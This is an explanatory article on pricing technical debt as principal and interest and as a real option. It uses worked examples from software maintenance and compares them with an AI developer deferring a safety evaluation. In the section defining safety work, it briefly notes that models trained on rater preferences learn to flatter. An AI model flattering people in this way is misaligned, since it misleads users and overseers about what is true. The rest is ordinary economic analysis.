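# Real-options valuation of technical debt and of deferred AI safety work

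## What are technical debt, present value and a real option?

Technical debt is the future cost that a software team creates when it chooses a quicker design or postpones engineering work. The term compares a shortcut to a loan because the team benefits early and bears the cost later. Some software economists take the comparison literally and calculate the cost of the postponed work as a lender would. Others treat the work as an option, a right to do something later that its holder may never use, because teams sometimes learn by waiting that nobody needs the work.

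In one invented case, a team that runs an online shop puts off refactoring its payment code (restructuring it without changing what it does). Until someone does the work, every new payment feature takes a few days longer. In a second invented case, an AI developer releases a model but puts off an evaluation, a test of whether the model could help a criminal break into a hospital's network. The developer's staff may notice nothing while the test is undone. If the model does have the ability, the hospital learns of it first, through an attack, and stolen medical records cannot be made secret again. The question is whether the methods used to value the first delay can also value the second.

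### Where the debt comparison came from

The programmer Ward Cunningham (1992) introduced the comparison in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a short report to a conference on object-oriented programming. He described a program that helped managers of cash portfolios keep their accounts. New kinds of security kept entering that market, so the small team grew the program from a working prototype and rewrote its mature sections many times, which Cunningham called consolidation. He argued that immature code might work well and satisfy the customer, but too much of it would leave a program that nobody could master.

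Cunningham used debt to explain why. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote. A little debt speeds the work if the team soon repays it with a rewrite, and the interest is the time that programmers spend on "not-quite-right code." Under the rival waterfall method, a team works out the whole program in detail before anyone starts coding, which Cunningham compared to paying in full up front.

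He returned to the subject in a 2009 video, which Kim and Wang transcribed in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*. He had needed to explain the refactoring to his boss, and he chose a financial analogy because the product was financial software. The debt was the gap between the program and the team's later understanding of the program's subject, which would keep causing programmers trouble. A team that ships and learns but never updates the program to reflect what it learned is like a credit-card holder whose whole income ends up going to interest.

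Cunningham also used the video to reject the popular reading that going into debt means writing bad code now and intending to tidy it later. "I'm never in favor of writing code poorly," he said. He argued that programmers must write clean code to be able to repay the debt. If the code is clean, they can still see what they were thinking when they wrote it, and can refactor it once they know better.

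Later users of the term mostly dropped that condition. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, extended the term beyond first-time code. By 2020 it had become a common way to explain internal quality problems to people without technical training, according to *Measuring affective states from technical debt* (2020). Wiese (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management*, reproduces a list of twelve types that runs from duplicated code and missing documentation to passwords stored in plain text and communication barriers inside a company. *An Analysis of Technical Debt Management Through Resources Allocation Policies* (2016) repeats an older complaint that indiscriminate use has diluted the metaphor. The complaint is justified when the aim is to price debt, because duplicated code takes up working hours every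 month, while a plain-text password may do no harm for years before an attacker uses it.

Researchers tried to define technical debt at a 2016 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. In their definition, as Wiese quotes it, technical debt consists of design or implementation choices that are convenient in the short term but make later changes more costly or impossible, and its impact is "limited to internal system qualities". The postponed refactoring fits this definition well, but the postponed evaluation fits badly because its main cost falls on the hospital, which is outside the system. The looser definition (any future cost from a quicker design or postponed engineering work) covers both cases because it doesn't specify who bears the cost.

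The textbook chapter *Technical Debt*, on machine-learning projects, uses the example of delivery robots that share the pavement with pedestrians. It follows the software writer Martin Fowler in sorting debts by whether a team took them on deliberately and whether doing so was prudent or reckless. Its example of recklessness is skipping safety tests of the robot's perception. The consequences it lists there are bad publicity, legal liability and lost operating licences, which all fall on the company, and it mentions the pedestrian only as a possible source of liability.

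### Principal and interest

The principal of a technical debt is the cost of doing the postponed work. In software, the interest is the extra cost to the team until that work is done. *Towards an Holistic Definition of Requirements Debt* (2019) gives examples such as manual work that a script could do and effort wasted on needlessly complex code.

Suppose refactoring the online shop's tangled payment code would take 20 working days, and leaving it as it is adds two days to each month's work. The principal is 20 days and the interest is two days a month. After ten months, the team has spent 20 days on interest and still has to do the whole refactoring.

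Technical debt incurs interest only when somebody works on the affected code, unlike a bank loan, which accrues interest whatever the borrower does. Wiese points out that debt is not a problem in an old system that is due to be replaced and won't be modified again. The amount of interest therefore depends on plans that may change. Estimating principal and estimating interest each require their own methods, and much of the literature uses the financial terms without doing the calculations. *Strategic Technical Debt* (2026), which does treat debt formally, describes the field's financial instruments as "metaphors, not models".

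In AI safety, "interest" will instead have to mean the growth in the cost of doing the postponed work. The harm that may happen in the meantime is a separate quantity.

### Discounting and net present value

The team pays for a refactoring now and collects the savings over years. To compare the cost with the savings, it can discount each future sum to its present value, which is what that sum is worth today. At a yearly discount rate *r*, the present value of a sum that arrives in *t* years is the sum divided by (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>. The usual justification is that money in hand can earn a return in the meantime, and that people prefer benefits sooner. The British government appraises its short-term proposals at 3.5% a year after inflation, the rate in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*. At that rate, £100 a year from now is worth about £96.60 today.

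Net present value (NPV) is the sum of expected future benefits minus costs, each discounted to today. If the refactoring costs £10,000 now and saves £6,000 at the end of each of the next two years (illustrative figures again), then

$$\text{NPV} = -10{,}000 + \frac{6{,}000}{1.035} + \frac{6{,}000}{1.035^2} \approx 1{,}398.$$

The result is positive, so the work pays for itself.

"Expected" means that each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the company will scrap the payment code next week, in which case the refactoring would save nothing. The expected saving then drops to £4,500 a year and the NPV to about minus £1,451. On that figure the team should leave the code alone, even though the work has a three-in-four chance of being worth doing.

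The analyst must also choose whose benefits and costs to count. HM Treasury tells officials to apply its discount factors to social costs and benefits, which include those of outsiders. A company calculating an NPV for its own purposes normally counts only its own money. A delay can therefore have a positive NPV for the company but a negative one for the public under the same formula.

### Options, financial and real

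In the example with the one-in-four chance, a third choice is to wait a week and see. The plain NPV test leaves this out because it compares only doing the work today with not doing it. The economist Robert Pindyck raised this objection to the way governments judge environmental rules. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998), he argued that adopting a policy is rarely a now-or-never choice, and he treated society's freedom to adopt it later as an option with its own value.

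The idea of a real option comes from finance. A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a price fixed in advance. That price is called the strike, and the date the right lapses is called the expiry. Suppose a share trades at £100 today, and an investor pays £15 for the right to buy it for £100 in a year. If the share then trades at £130, the investor buys it for £100, sells it for £130 and makes £15 after the cost of the option. If it trades at £70, the investor lets the option lapse and loses £15, however far the share has fallen. The seller of the option must hand over the share for £100 if the investor chooses to buy, even when it is worth £130.

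Volatility means how widely the future value of the asset may vary. Suppose two shares both trade at £100. The first will end the year at £90 or £110, and the second at £70 or £130, with even odds in each case. Both have an average final price of £100, but a right to buy at £100 is worth more on the second share. It pays £10 or nothing on the first, an average of £5, and £30 or nothing on the second, an average of £15. The holder doesn't have to buy if the price falls, so a wider spread raises the possible payoff without making the bad outcome worse. The idea that uncertainty can be a reason to postpone work is based on this effect.

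A real option is the right, without the obligation, to make a non-financial investment later. An oil company that holds a drilling licence has one. The team with the payment code also has one, in the sense that it can refactor next month or next year if the work then looks worthwhile.

| Term | Call option on a share | Postponed refactoring |
|---|---|---|
| What the option gives access to | The share | The savings from cleaner code |
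| Strike | £100, fixed by contract | The cost of doing the refactoring, which is the principal |
| Expiry | One year from today | The day the company retires the code |
| Volatility | How widely the share price may vary | How widely the savings may vary, for example with the number of new features that customers want |

The analogy with a financial option is loose in places. No contract fixes the cost of a refactoring, which may rise as the code grows, and tidier payment code has no market price. The team also loses two days a month while it waits. The closest financial parallel is a dividend, which goes to the owner of a share and not to the holder of an option on it. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how that lost time compares with the value of what the team may learn.

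### Sunk costs and irreversible harm

Two kinds of irreversibility affect the decision to wait, in opposite ways. One is a sunk cost, which is spending that can't be recovered. Pindyck's example is a power company that has to install scrubbers to clean the exhaust gases from its coal plants. The company can't get that money back if later research shows that the pollution did little damage. Acting now gives up the chance to learn first, and a cost-benefit analysis that ignores this is biased towards acting too soon.

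The money has not been spent yet, and because it can't be recovered once spent, there is good reason to be careful. This differs from the familiar advice to ignore sunk costs, which concerns money already spent.

Irreversible harm is damage that later effort cannot repair. Greenhouse gases would stay in the atmosphere for many years even after drastic cuts in emissions, and a ruined ecosystem may never recover. Pindyck calls the benefit of preventing such damage now a "sunk benefit", and an analysis that leaves it out leans towards acting too late. In his account, whether this benefit outweighs the value of waiting depends on the kind and amount of uncertainty.

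Expensive mistakes are easy to confuse with irreversible ones. The delivery-robot company in *Technical Debt* might discover, after ordering thousands of units, that the robots should have had spare sensors. Adding the sensors would be expensive, but the company could still do it. If a robot had already crippled a pedestrian, the refit would not undo the injury.

Both kinds occur in AI development. Staff hours spent on an evaluation are a sunk cost, like those spent on refactoring. Publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, is close to a pure case of an irreversible step. Casper and Mindermann (2026) observe in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that the risks spread irreversibly after such a release and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. A developer who tests the model afterwards may learn that publishing was a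 mistake, but cannot recall the copies. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can switch it off, though this doesn't undo harm the model has already helped someone cause.

Governments face a version of the same conflict, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for firm evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

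### What counts as safety work

Safety work means alignment research, safety evaluations, monitoring and safeguards meant to prevent harm from an AI system. Bengio and colleagues define a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm through either malicious misuse or malfunction, so safety work has to address both.

- **Alignment research** aims to make a model use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The main method in use trains the model towards answers that human raters like, and one known defect of the method is that models learn to flatter.
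- **Safety evaluations** are systematic assessments of what a system can do, how it tends to behave and how easily somebody can misuse it. They include standard test sets and red-teaming, in which people or automated systems play the attacker and search for weaknesses.
- **Monitoring** means inspecting a system while it runs, for instance by watching users' requests for signs of crime or by reading the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.
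- **Safeguards** are protective measures such as removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering what goes into and comes out of a model, or cutting an AI agent off from the internet.

Casper and Mindermann divide the research field differently, into risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience. Societal resilience includes work such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Governments and other industries are responsible for much of this work, so an AI developer is seldom the one who postpones it.

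Alignment research costs money, aims to prevent harm and can wait until next year, which is enough to make it postponed safety work when a developer puts it off. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that alignment should not count as part of safety at all, because a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still hurt people. This is a sound warning about evidence, since a developer who has shown that a model follows instructions has not yet shown that it is safe, but it does not stop alignment research from being safety work.

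Unlike refactoring, evaluations are done to produce information. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The team with the untidy payment code can wait and learn from events whether the refactoring is worth doing, but an AI developer who postpones an evaluation also postpones one of the main ways to learn what other work the model needs.

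## How is deferred software maintenance priced as principal and interest?

The online shop's team can treat its postponed refactoring as a loan and ask whether paying it off early would save anything. It should repair now if the interest it would avoid (in software, the extra work that the unrepaired code causes), discounted to today, comes to more than the principal:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{I_t}{(1+r)^t} > P$$

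Here *P* is the principal, *I<sub>t</sub>* is the interest avoided in year *t*, *r* is the yearly discount rate, and *T* is the number of years the team expects to keep changing the code. This is the NPV test with the cost moved to the other side. Both sides can be measured in money or person-days, as long as they use the same unit.

In his web article *Technical Debt*, Martin Fowler gives the example of a feature that takes six days to add instead of four because the code is confusing. Cleaning up the code would take five days. Doing that first would lose the team three days if it had one such feature to add, but save it one day if it had three.

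### A worked example

Suppose a repair takes 100 person-days and saves 30 a year for five years (the worked figures in this section are illustrative). The savings total 150 person-days before discounting. Discounted at 10% a year, they are worth about 114 today, more than the 100 the repair takes, so the repair is worth doing.

Now suppose the company has a 20% chance each year of retiring the system, after which the repair saves nothing. The team has an 80% chance of getting the first year's saving, a 64% chance of getting the second year's, and so on.

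| Year | Saving, discounted at 10% | Chance that the system is still in use | Expected discounted saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.3 | 80% | 21.8 |
| 2 | 24.8 | 64% | 15.9 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 51% | 11.5 |
| 4 | 20.5 | 41% | 8.4 |
| 5 | 18.6 | 33% | 6.1 |
| Total | 113.7 | | 63.7 |

The saving is now worth about 64 person-days, so the team should leave the code alone. The table excludes the saving for the year in which the company retires the system. Including that year's full saving would raise the total to about 80 person-days, which is still too little to justify changing the code.

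Even the original case for repair was fragile. A 5% yearly chance of retirement would reduce the saving to about 99 person-days. The saving would fall to about the same level if the true interest were 26 days a year instead of 30, and the repair would then lose money. Few teams can estimate their interest to within four days in thirty.

Ampatzoglou (2021), in *Economics-driven Technical Debt Management*, concludes that managing technical debt may be an unnecessary overhead for systems that have a short expected life or seldom change. Like any plain NPV test, this rule leaves out the choice of repairing later, which option models exist largely to value.

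### The chance that nobody needs the repair

Retiring a system stops all the interest on its technical debt at once. More often, the system stays in use but never needs the changes that the bad code would have made harder. A team might worry for years about a module that supports only one currency, while the company never sells abroad.

*A Simulation Study of Practical Methods for Technical Debt Management* (Griffith, Taffahi and colleagues, 2014) describes a formal framework from 2013 in which Klaus Schmid separated potential from effective technical debt. Potential debt is anything that someone might identify as debt, and effective debt is the part that causes concern and that the team plans to repair. A tool that lists every flaw in a program reports potential debt, only some of which will ever lead to any cost.

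The reasoning leads to a comparison of expected costs. In simplified notation, and leaving out discounting, the team should repair if

$$\sum_i p_i \,(c_i - c_i^{*}) > P,$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the team will ever have to make change *i*, *c<sub>i</sub>* is the cost of that change in the code as it stands, and *c<sub>i</sub>*<sup>\*</sup> is its cost after the repair.

Suppose a repair takes 20 days and would help with three possible changes. It would save 10 days on a change that is 90% likely, 20 days on one that is 30% likely and 40 days on one that is 10% likely. Without the repair, the team would spend 70 extra days if it had to make all three changes. The expected saving is 9 + 6 + 4 = 19 days, one day less than the repair takes, so the repair isn't worth it.

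The same weighting applies before a team takes a shortcut. Suppose a quick version of a feature saves 10 days now, and replacing it with a proper version would take 15 days later, but the team will have to replace it only if customers like the feature. If the chance of that is 50%, the expected replacement time is 7.5 days, so the shortcut saves 2.5 days on average. If the chance is above two in three, the shortcut loses time on average. Such a shortcut resembles a contingent claim, a contract that pays out only if some event occurs.

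The probabilities are hard to trust because they come from people who want to ship and so have a motive to guess low. The average also doesn't show the 40-day change, which might arrive in the week of a deadline.

Schmid (2013), in *On the limits of the technical debt metaphor*, granted that the metaphor had brought attention to the field and made the subject easier to talk about, but suspected that it was also sidetracking research.

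### Estimating the principal

Counting is the most direct method. CAST, a company that sells tools for checking software quality, scans a program for violations of good coding practice and prices the repairs. In general form,

$$P = w \sum_k n_k h_k,$$

where *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number of violations of type *k*, *h<sub>k</sub>* is the number of hours it takes to fix one, and *w* is the hourly wage. The 100-day repair in the worked example might consist of 200 small violations at half an hour each and 50 large ones at 14 hours each, which makes 800 hours. At $75 an hour, that is $60,000. The large violations account for 700 of the 800 hours, so a mistake about how long they take matters far more than a miscount of the small ones.

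CAST estimated the average debt at $3.61 per line of code, or $1,083,000 for a program of 300,000 lines. It counted only problems highly likely to severely disrupt the business. According to the trade publication CIO, the company searched for as many as 1,800 types of violation and assumed repairs cost $75 an hour. At that rate, the 300,000-line program would need about 14,400 hours of work, or roughly eight years of one programmer's time. The two sources give different samples for the $3.61 figure. CIO reported 745 applications with 365 million lines of code, while CAST gives 1,400 applications with 550 million lines.

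Nugroho, Visser and Kuipers (2011) rated the quality of a whole system on a scale of up to five stars and defined the principal as the rework needed to reach a higher rating. This gives a manager a target, whereas a list of violations implies that the team should fix all of them. The size of the principal depends on which rating the manager aims for.

Neither method is very reliable. Arvanitou, Argyriadou and colleagues, in *Quantifying TD Interest*, note that there are more than 20 tools for measuring principal and that they agree rather poorly with one another. A count of violations also misses debts that break no coding rule. Martini, Bosch and Chaudron (2015), in *Investigating Architectural Technical Debt accumulation and refactoring over time*, found that the best architecture (the overall arrangement of parts) for a product could change as the business changed. Sound code can therefore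 come to carry debt without anyone changing it.

### Estimating the interest

Interest is even harder to price than principal. In 2022, Arvanitou and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 articles on technical debt and maintenance costs and found only six that gave a formula for interest. They say this is because an exact calculation would require comparing the system with a debt-free version, which nobody has built, and knowing in advance what changes people will ask for.

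The formula from Nugroho and colleagues replaces the debt-free version with a five-star one. Yearly maintenance effort is

$$ME = \frac{MF \times RV}{QF}, \qquad QF = 2^{(q-3)/2}.$$

*MF* is the fraction of the code changed in a year, *RV* is the effort needed to rebuild the whole system, and *q* is the system's rating in stars. Interest is the maintenance effort at the system's present rating minus the maintenance effort at five stars.

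A three-star system would take 200 person-months to rebuild, and its team changes 15% of it each year. Maintenance effort is divided by a quality factor, *QF*, which is 1 at three stars and 2 at five, so maintenance takes 30 person-months a year now and would take 15 at five stars. The interest is the difference, 15 person-months a year. If raising the system to five stars meant redoing a fifth of it, the principal would be about 40 person-months. Discounted at 10% a year over five years, the avoided interest is worth about 57 person-months, which is more than the principal, so the team should do the work. If the system also has a 20% chance of being retired each year, the avoided interest is worth only about 32 person-months, too little to justify the upgrade.

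The result depends heavily on the exponent, which doubles the cost of maintenance for every two stars lost. Earlier research supports the general idea that better code is cheaper to change, but a team can't assume the doubling holds for its own system. The rebuild value also rises as the program grows, so the yearly interest increases even if quality stays the same.

Falessi and Reichel take the number of defects per changed line in code that breaks the rules and subtract the rate expected from past data for code that breaks none. Nord and colleagues estimate rework by multiplying the number of dependencies on a part of the system, the days needed to build the new part, and the share of the system that an average change affects. With four dependencies, ten days of building and a share of 15%, the estimate is six days of rework.

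Guo and colleagues use "interest" differently, to mean the cost of doing a postponed task later minus what it would have cost on time. If a refactoring would have taken 20 days last year and takes 26 now, the interest is six days, even if the untidy code slowed nobody down in between. A team that added this increase to the yearly maintenance burden without saying so would be mixing two different quantities.

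Stochel (2023), in *Business-Driven Technical Debt Management Using Continuous Debt Valuation Approach (CoDVA)*, ranks repairs by how much they would help with planned features instead of pricing interest. The ranking accounts for each feature's business priority, the cost of the repair and the chance that the plan will change. In Stochel's example, one repair scores 3.24 and ranks second of four. When the priority of a feature it supports drops from 0.9 to 0.6, its score falls to 2.16 and it ranks last. Product managers already set such priorities, so the method needs little new data. But it only ranks repairs, and doesn't show whether even the first is worth its cost.

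### How much financial method is there?

Deferred software maintenance is priced as principal and interest less often than the vocabulary suggests. *The financial aspect of managing technical debt* (Ampatzoglou, Ampatzoglou and colleagues, 2015) reviews research that treats the debt in financial terms. It covers 69 studies, selected from 1,173 search results, and provides a glossary and a classification of the financial approaches. Principal and interest were the terms researchers used most.

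In *Establishing a Framework for Managing Interest in Technical Debt*, the same group (Ampatzoglou, Ampatzoglou and colleagues) looked more closely at the 29 studies that dealt with interest. About 82% described interest as extra effort or cost during maintenance, so the studies agreed reasonably well on its meaning. Only about 28% allowed for the possibility that interest might never fall due, 21% considered how it changes over time, and five (17%) proposed a way to measure it. The group concluded that the field had made too little use of economic methods, and no study had applied economists' theories of interest.

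Research on decisions about the future shows a similar gap. Economists and psychologists use the term "intertemporal choice" for a trade-off between costs and benefits that arrive at different times, and the term fits technical debt well. Becker, Walker and McCord (2017), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Intertemporal Choice in Software Engineering*, searched three databases for software engineering papers that used the term and found none. They add that engineers may still study such choices under other names. Still, the finding suggests that software researchers had borrowed the arithmetic of discounting without much of the evidence on how people weigh the future.

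### What debt has cost real teams

The most useful figures come from developers' own reports. For *Software Developer Productivity Loss Due to Technical Debt* (2019), Besker, Martini and Bosch surveyed 43 developers at six companies repeatedly over seven weeks, then interviewed developers and managers. The developers reported that technical debt wasted an average of 23% of their working time. They most often spent that time on additional testing.

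In an earlier survey by members of the same group, 258 software practitioners estimated the waste at 36%. That survey included several roles besides developers, so exaggeration may not explain the whole gap. Still, repeated reports on recent work are better evidence than a single guess about work in general, so the lower figure is safer to use.

The survey is also limited because its companies came from the researchers' own network and each developer had to judge how long a task would have taken in cleaner code. The larger problem for pricing is that the 23% figure covers time lost to all the debt a developer meets. For ten developers who each work 220 days a year, that is about 506 days, but no single repair would recover all of them. The repayment rule requires the saving from one particular repair, which the survey can't provide.

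Besker and colleagues also found that in a quarter of the cases where developers ran into existing debt, they were forced to add more. If debt spreads in this way, the interest grows. If the 30 days a year in the worked example grew by 10% annually, the saving would be worth about 136 person-days, up from 114. Accounting for the chance of retirement would reduce it to about 73, still too little to justify the repair.

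Interest need not grow so smoothly. Martini and colleagues studied seven sites of five large companies over 18 months and conducted more than 50 hours of formal interviews. Architectural debt built up steadily until it caused a crisis in development, and companies often refactored only in response. The study is qualitative and doesn't estimate what the crises cost, but it casts doubt on assuming constant yearly interest for architectural debt, which may cost little for years and then stop new features almost entirely.

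The simulation in *An Analysis of Technical Debt Management Through Resources Allocation Policies* supports the same conclusion. A maintenance team that concentrated too heavily on new functions could spend more and deliver fewer functions than one that made regular preventive repairs. This is weaker evidence than the two field studies, because the modellers assumed from the start that software becomes harder to maintain as people add to it.

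### What coding agents change

The cost figures above are for human programmers. CAST's price is calculated from an hourly wage, and Besker and colleagues carried out their study in 2016 and 2017. A team that gives much of its maintenance to coding agents, which are AI systems that write, change and test code with little supervision, needs new estimates of both principal and interest.

Whether a repair is worthwhile depends on the ratio of principal to interest. In the worked example without retirement, a repair is worthwhile if it costs less than about 3.8 years' interest. With the 20% chance of retirement, the limit is about 2.1 years' interest. An agent that halves both the principal and the interest therefore does not change the decision.

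Agents can make bad code easier to repair but also easier to live with, which weakens the case for repair. Suppose an agent cuts the 100-day repair to 50 days, while the team still loses 30 days a year to the tangled code. Even allowing for the chance that the code is retired, repair would save 64 days, which is more than the 50 it takes, so the team should repair. If the agent also cuts the yearly loss to 15 days by handling tangled code well, the saving drops to about 32 days and the team should leave the code as it is.

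Human testing and review may limit how far the principal falls. If they take 70 of the 100 days, an agent that does the rest for free lowers the principal only to 70 days, which is still more than 64.

Agents can also add debt while making each repair cheaper. If the cost of fixing a violation halves but the number of violations triples, the principal goes up by half. A team would have to record repair hours and extra maintenance hours separately to find out which effect is larger in its own code, because a fall in total hours could also mean that it had stopped making repairs.

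## When is it worth waiting to repair software?

A repair can pass the NPV test today and still be worth more if the team waits a year, because the test leaves out the option to wait. This matters if the team can't recover the working days it spends and will know more next year about whether it needs the repair.

### A repair that can wait a year

In this illustrative case, rewriting the module that supports only one currency takes 100 person-days, either now or in a year. By then the company will have decided whether to sell abroad. If it does, the rewrite will be worth 200 person-days. If it doesn't, the rewrite will only make the code tidier, which will be worth 40. The two outcomes are equally likely, both values are as of next year, and the discount rate is 10%.

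$$\text{Rewrite now: } \frac{0.5 \times 200 + 0.5 \times 40}{1.1} - 100 \approx 9.1$$

$$\text{Wait: } \frac{0.5 \times (200 - 100)}{1.1} \approx 45.5$$

The 40 doesn't appear in the second line because a team that waits and learns that the company is staying at home doesn't do the rewrite. The NPV of acting now is positive, but waiting is worth 36.4 person-days more. Of that difference, 9.1 comes from spending the 100 days a year later. The other 27.3 comes from learning, and is the discounted value of avoiding a 50% chance of losing 60 person-days.

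The comparison so far leaves out interest, the extra work that the old module causes during the year. Rewriting now avoids that work, so waiting is better unless a year's interest has a present value above 36.4 person-days, equivalent to 40 person-days due at the end of the year. The team can therefore wait if the module wastes two days a month (24 a year), but should rewrite it at once if it wastes four (48 a year). Harm to anyone outside the team would also count against waiting.

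Spreading the outcomes further apart makes waiting more attractive, even though the average benefit stays at 120.

| Benefit in a year | Value of rewriting now | Value of waiting | Present value of interest at which acting now breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 or 100 | 9.1 | 18.2 | 9.1 |
| 200 or 40 | 9.1 | 45.5 | 36.4 |
| 240 or 0 | 9.1 | 63.6 | 54.5 |

In the top row, the team would make the repair whatever it learned during the year, because even the worse outcome covers the cost. Waiting only lets it pay later. Uncertainty is a reason to wait only when the team could learn something that would make it decide against the repair.

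The size of the good outcome does not affect the timing. If selling abroad made the rewrite worth 300 instead of 200, the value of acting now and the value of waiting would both rise by 45.5, and the gap between them would still be 36.4. A large possible benefit is therefore a reason to do the rewrite at some point, but not a reason to do it this year. The case for waiting depends on how likely the repair is to prove a mistake and how much that mistake would cost.

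### How far must the benefit exceed the cost?

Economists applied the same reasoning to investment earlier. Pindyck (1990) argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that the NPV rule as business schools usually teach it is wrong for spending that a firm can postpone but can't undo. His example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with even odds, and stay there. At a 10% discount rate the factory is worth $1,100, so building it now has an NPV of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an NPV of $386.

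Pindyck treats the $386 as part of the cost of building now, because a firm that builds gives up its option to wait. The full cost is $1,186, which is more than the factory is worth. If the factory cost less than about $642, the firm should build at once, since the revenue it would lose by waiting would exceed the value of what it might learn. Some firms can't wait because a competitor is about to enter the market or a patent is about to expire.

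A single year with two outcomes is a simplification. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) let the value of the benefits rise and fall continuously and calculated how high it should be before a firm invests. They found that, for reasonable inputs, the firm should wait until the benefits are worth twice the cost.

The formula is fairly short when the cost is fixed and the opportunity never expires, a case that McDonald and Siegel solved in a 1982 working paper of the same title. The firm should invest when the present value of the benefits, *V*, reaches a multiple of the cost, *P*:

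$$\frac{V}{P} = \frac{\beta}{\beta - 1}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\beta(\beta-1) + \alpha\beta = \rho$$

Here *σ* is the yearly volatility of *V*, *α* is its expected growth rate, *ρ* is the discount rate, and *β* is the solution greater than 1. If *σ*<sup>2</sup> is 0.02 (a volatility of about 14% a year), the discount rate is 2% and expected growth is zero, then *β* is 2, and the firm should wait until the benefits are double the cost. An opportunity whose benefits equal its cost has an NPV of zero, but under these assumptions the right to take it later is worth 25 cents for each dollar of cost.

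The multiple is sensitive to the discount rate. At 10%, with everything else the same, it drops to about 1.4. McDonald and Siegel also allowed for a sudden event that wipes out the benefits, and showed that its yearly probability acts like an addition to the discount rate. For software, that event could be the company retiring the system. A 20% yearly chance of retirement on top of the 10% discount rate lowers the multiple to 1.2. But the chance of retirement also makes *V* much smaller, so the lower multiple doesn't mean that a team should hurry to make the repair.

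Avinash Dixit and Pindyck developed this work into a 1994 book, which became a standard reference for software researchers who took up the subject.

### Designing software so that decisions can wait

Sullivan (1996), in *Software Design*, proposed treating design as a series of irreversible investments in software whose value is uncertain. On that view, the theory of financial options could explain rules of thumb that programmers already followed without a common theory. Boehm and Sullivan (1999), in *Software Economics*, describe how Sullivan and colleagues then applied option reasoning to modular programs, projects funded in phases, and design decisions that a team might delay or bring forward.

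Funding in phases lets a team buy information without paying for the whole job. Suppose the online shop can spend 10 of its 100 person-days on a trial page that takes a second currency, and that the trial shows at once whether foreign customers will buy (again, the figures are illustrative). The team spends the other 90 days only if they do. Before counting interest, this plan is worth

$$-10 + 0.5 \times \left(\frac{200}{1.1} - 90\right) \approx 35.9,$$

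which is less than the 45.5 from waiting. Now suppose the old module causes interest with a present value of 30 over the year. Rewriting now is worth 39.1 and waiting is still worth 45.5, but the trial is worth 50.9, because in the half of cases where it goes well the team finishes straight away and avoids the interest. The choice between acting and waiting can therefore be a false one if a small part of the work would settle the question.

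Boehm and Sullivan also use options to explain why companies rush products to market. Shipping a product is like exercising an option on a market. A competitor that enters first takes some of the revenue, so waiting has a cost, just as the holder of a stock option misses any dividends paid before exercising it. If the threat of competition is serious, a company may be right to ship early despite its uncertainty. As an example of keeping options open, they cite Microsoft, which built many applications out of independent features so that it could drop some late in development and still meet its deadline.

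The economists Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark applied option valuation to modularity itself. A module is a part that a team can change without changing the rest, so each module gives the team an option to replace it with something better. Suppose a program has two parts, and a redesign of either is equally likely to raise or lower the program's value by 30. If the parts are so tangled that the team must accept both redesigns or neither, it gains only when both succeed. That has a one-in-four chance and adds 60, so the option is worth 15. If the parts are separate modules, the team can keep whichever redesign succeeds, so it has an option worth 15 on each part, or 30 in all. Neither figure includes the cost of the redesigns or of separating the parts.

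Baldwin and Clark used this idea to explain how modular design shaped the computer industry over forty years. Financial option pricing normally requires a traded asset with the same risk as the asset being valued, but according to Boehm and Sullivan, Baldwin and Clark's method can value a module without one.

Option reasoning has also been used to defend leaving features out. In extreme programming, a method built on short cycles of work, the principle "You Aren't Going to Need It" means that programmers shouldn't build a feature until somebody needs it. Alzaghoul (2015), in *Value- and Debt-Aware Selection and Composition in Cloud-Based Service-Oriented Architectures*, reports that Erdogmus and Favaro explained this principle as an option to delay, which has value as long as the need is uncertain.

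### Putting a price on refactorings

Rami Bahsoon and Wolfgang Emmerich extended the approach to refactoring, treating its payoff as an option on the changes that a better structure would make easier. *Selecting Refactorings* (2012), by Mavridis, Ampatzoglou and colleagues, added measurements of programmers at work. The team produced four versions of a sales-management system of about 4,500 lines. Version 0 was the original, and each later version added one more refactoring: moving a piece of code to where it belonged, splitting up a long piece, and replacing case-by-case choices with polymorphism, which lets different kinds of object respond to the same command in their own ways.

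About 20 of the 100 junior programmers carried out the refactorings. The other 80 worked in four groups, one for each version, and extended the system in two ways. The researchers priced all this time at €6 an hour and used the total as the strike price. They assumed that the extended system would bring in about €1,000 whichever version the programmers started from, that the option would expire after four months, and that the interest rate was 15%.

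| Version | Hours to refactor | Hours to extend | Total hours | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 44.2 | 44.2 | €723 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 38.6 | 46.1 | €711 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 32.5 | 43.4 | €728 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 30.4 | 47.3 | €703 |

Every refactoring made the system quicker to extend, but only version 2 repaid its cost. In their discussion, Mavridis and colleagues call version 3 the most profitable, which must be a slip, because it has the lowest profit of the four in their figures.

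The option model adds little here. Ranking the versions by total hours gives the same order as ranking them by net profit. The expected revenue is so far above the strike that the programmers would go ahead in almost any circumstances, and only about €11 to €13 of each option's value comes from being able to wait. Version 2 beat the original by less than one hour, a small margin given that times within the group that worked on the original typically varied by more than eight hours.

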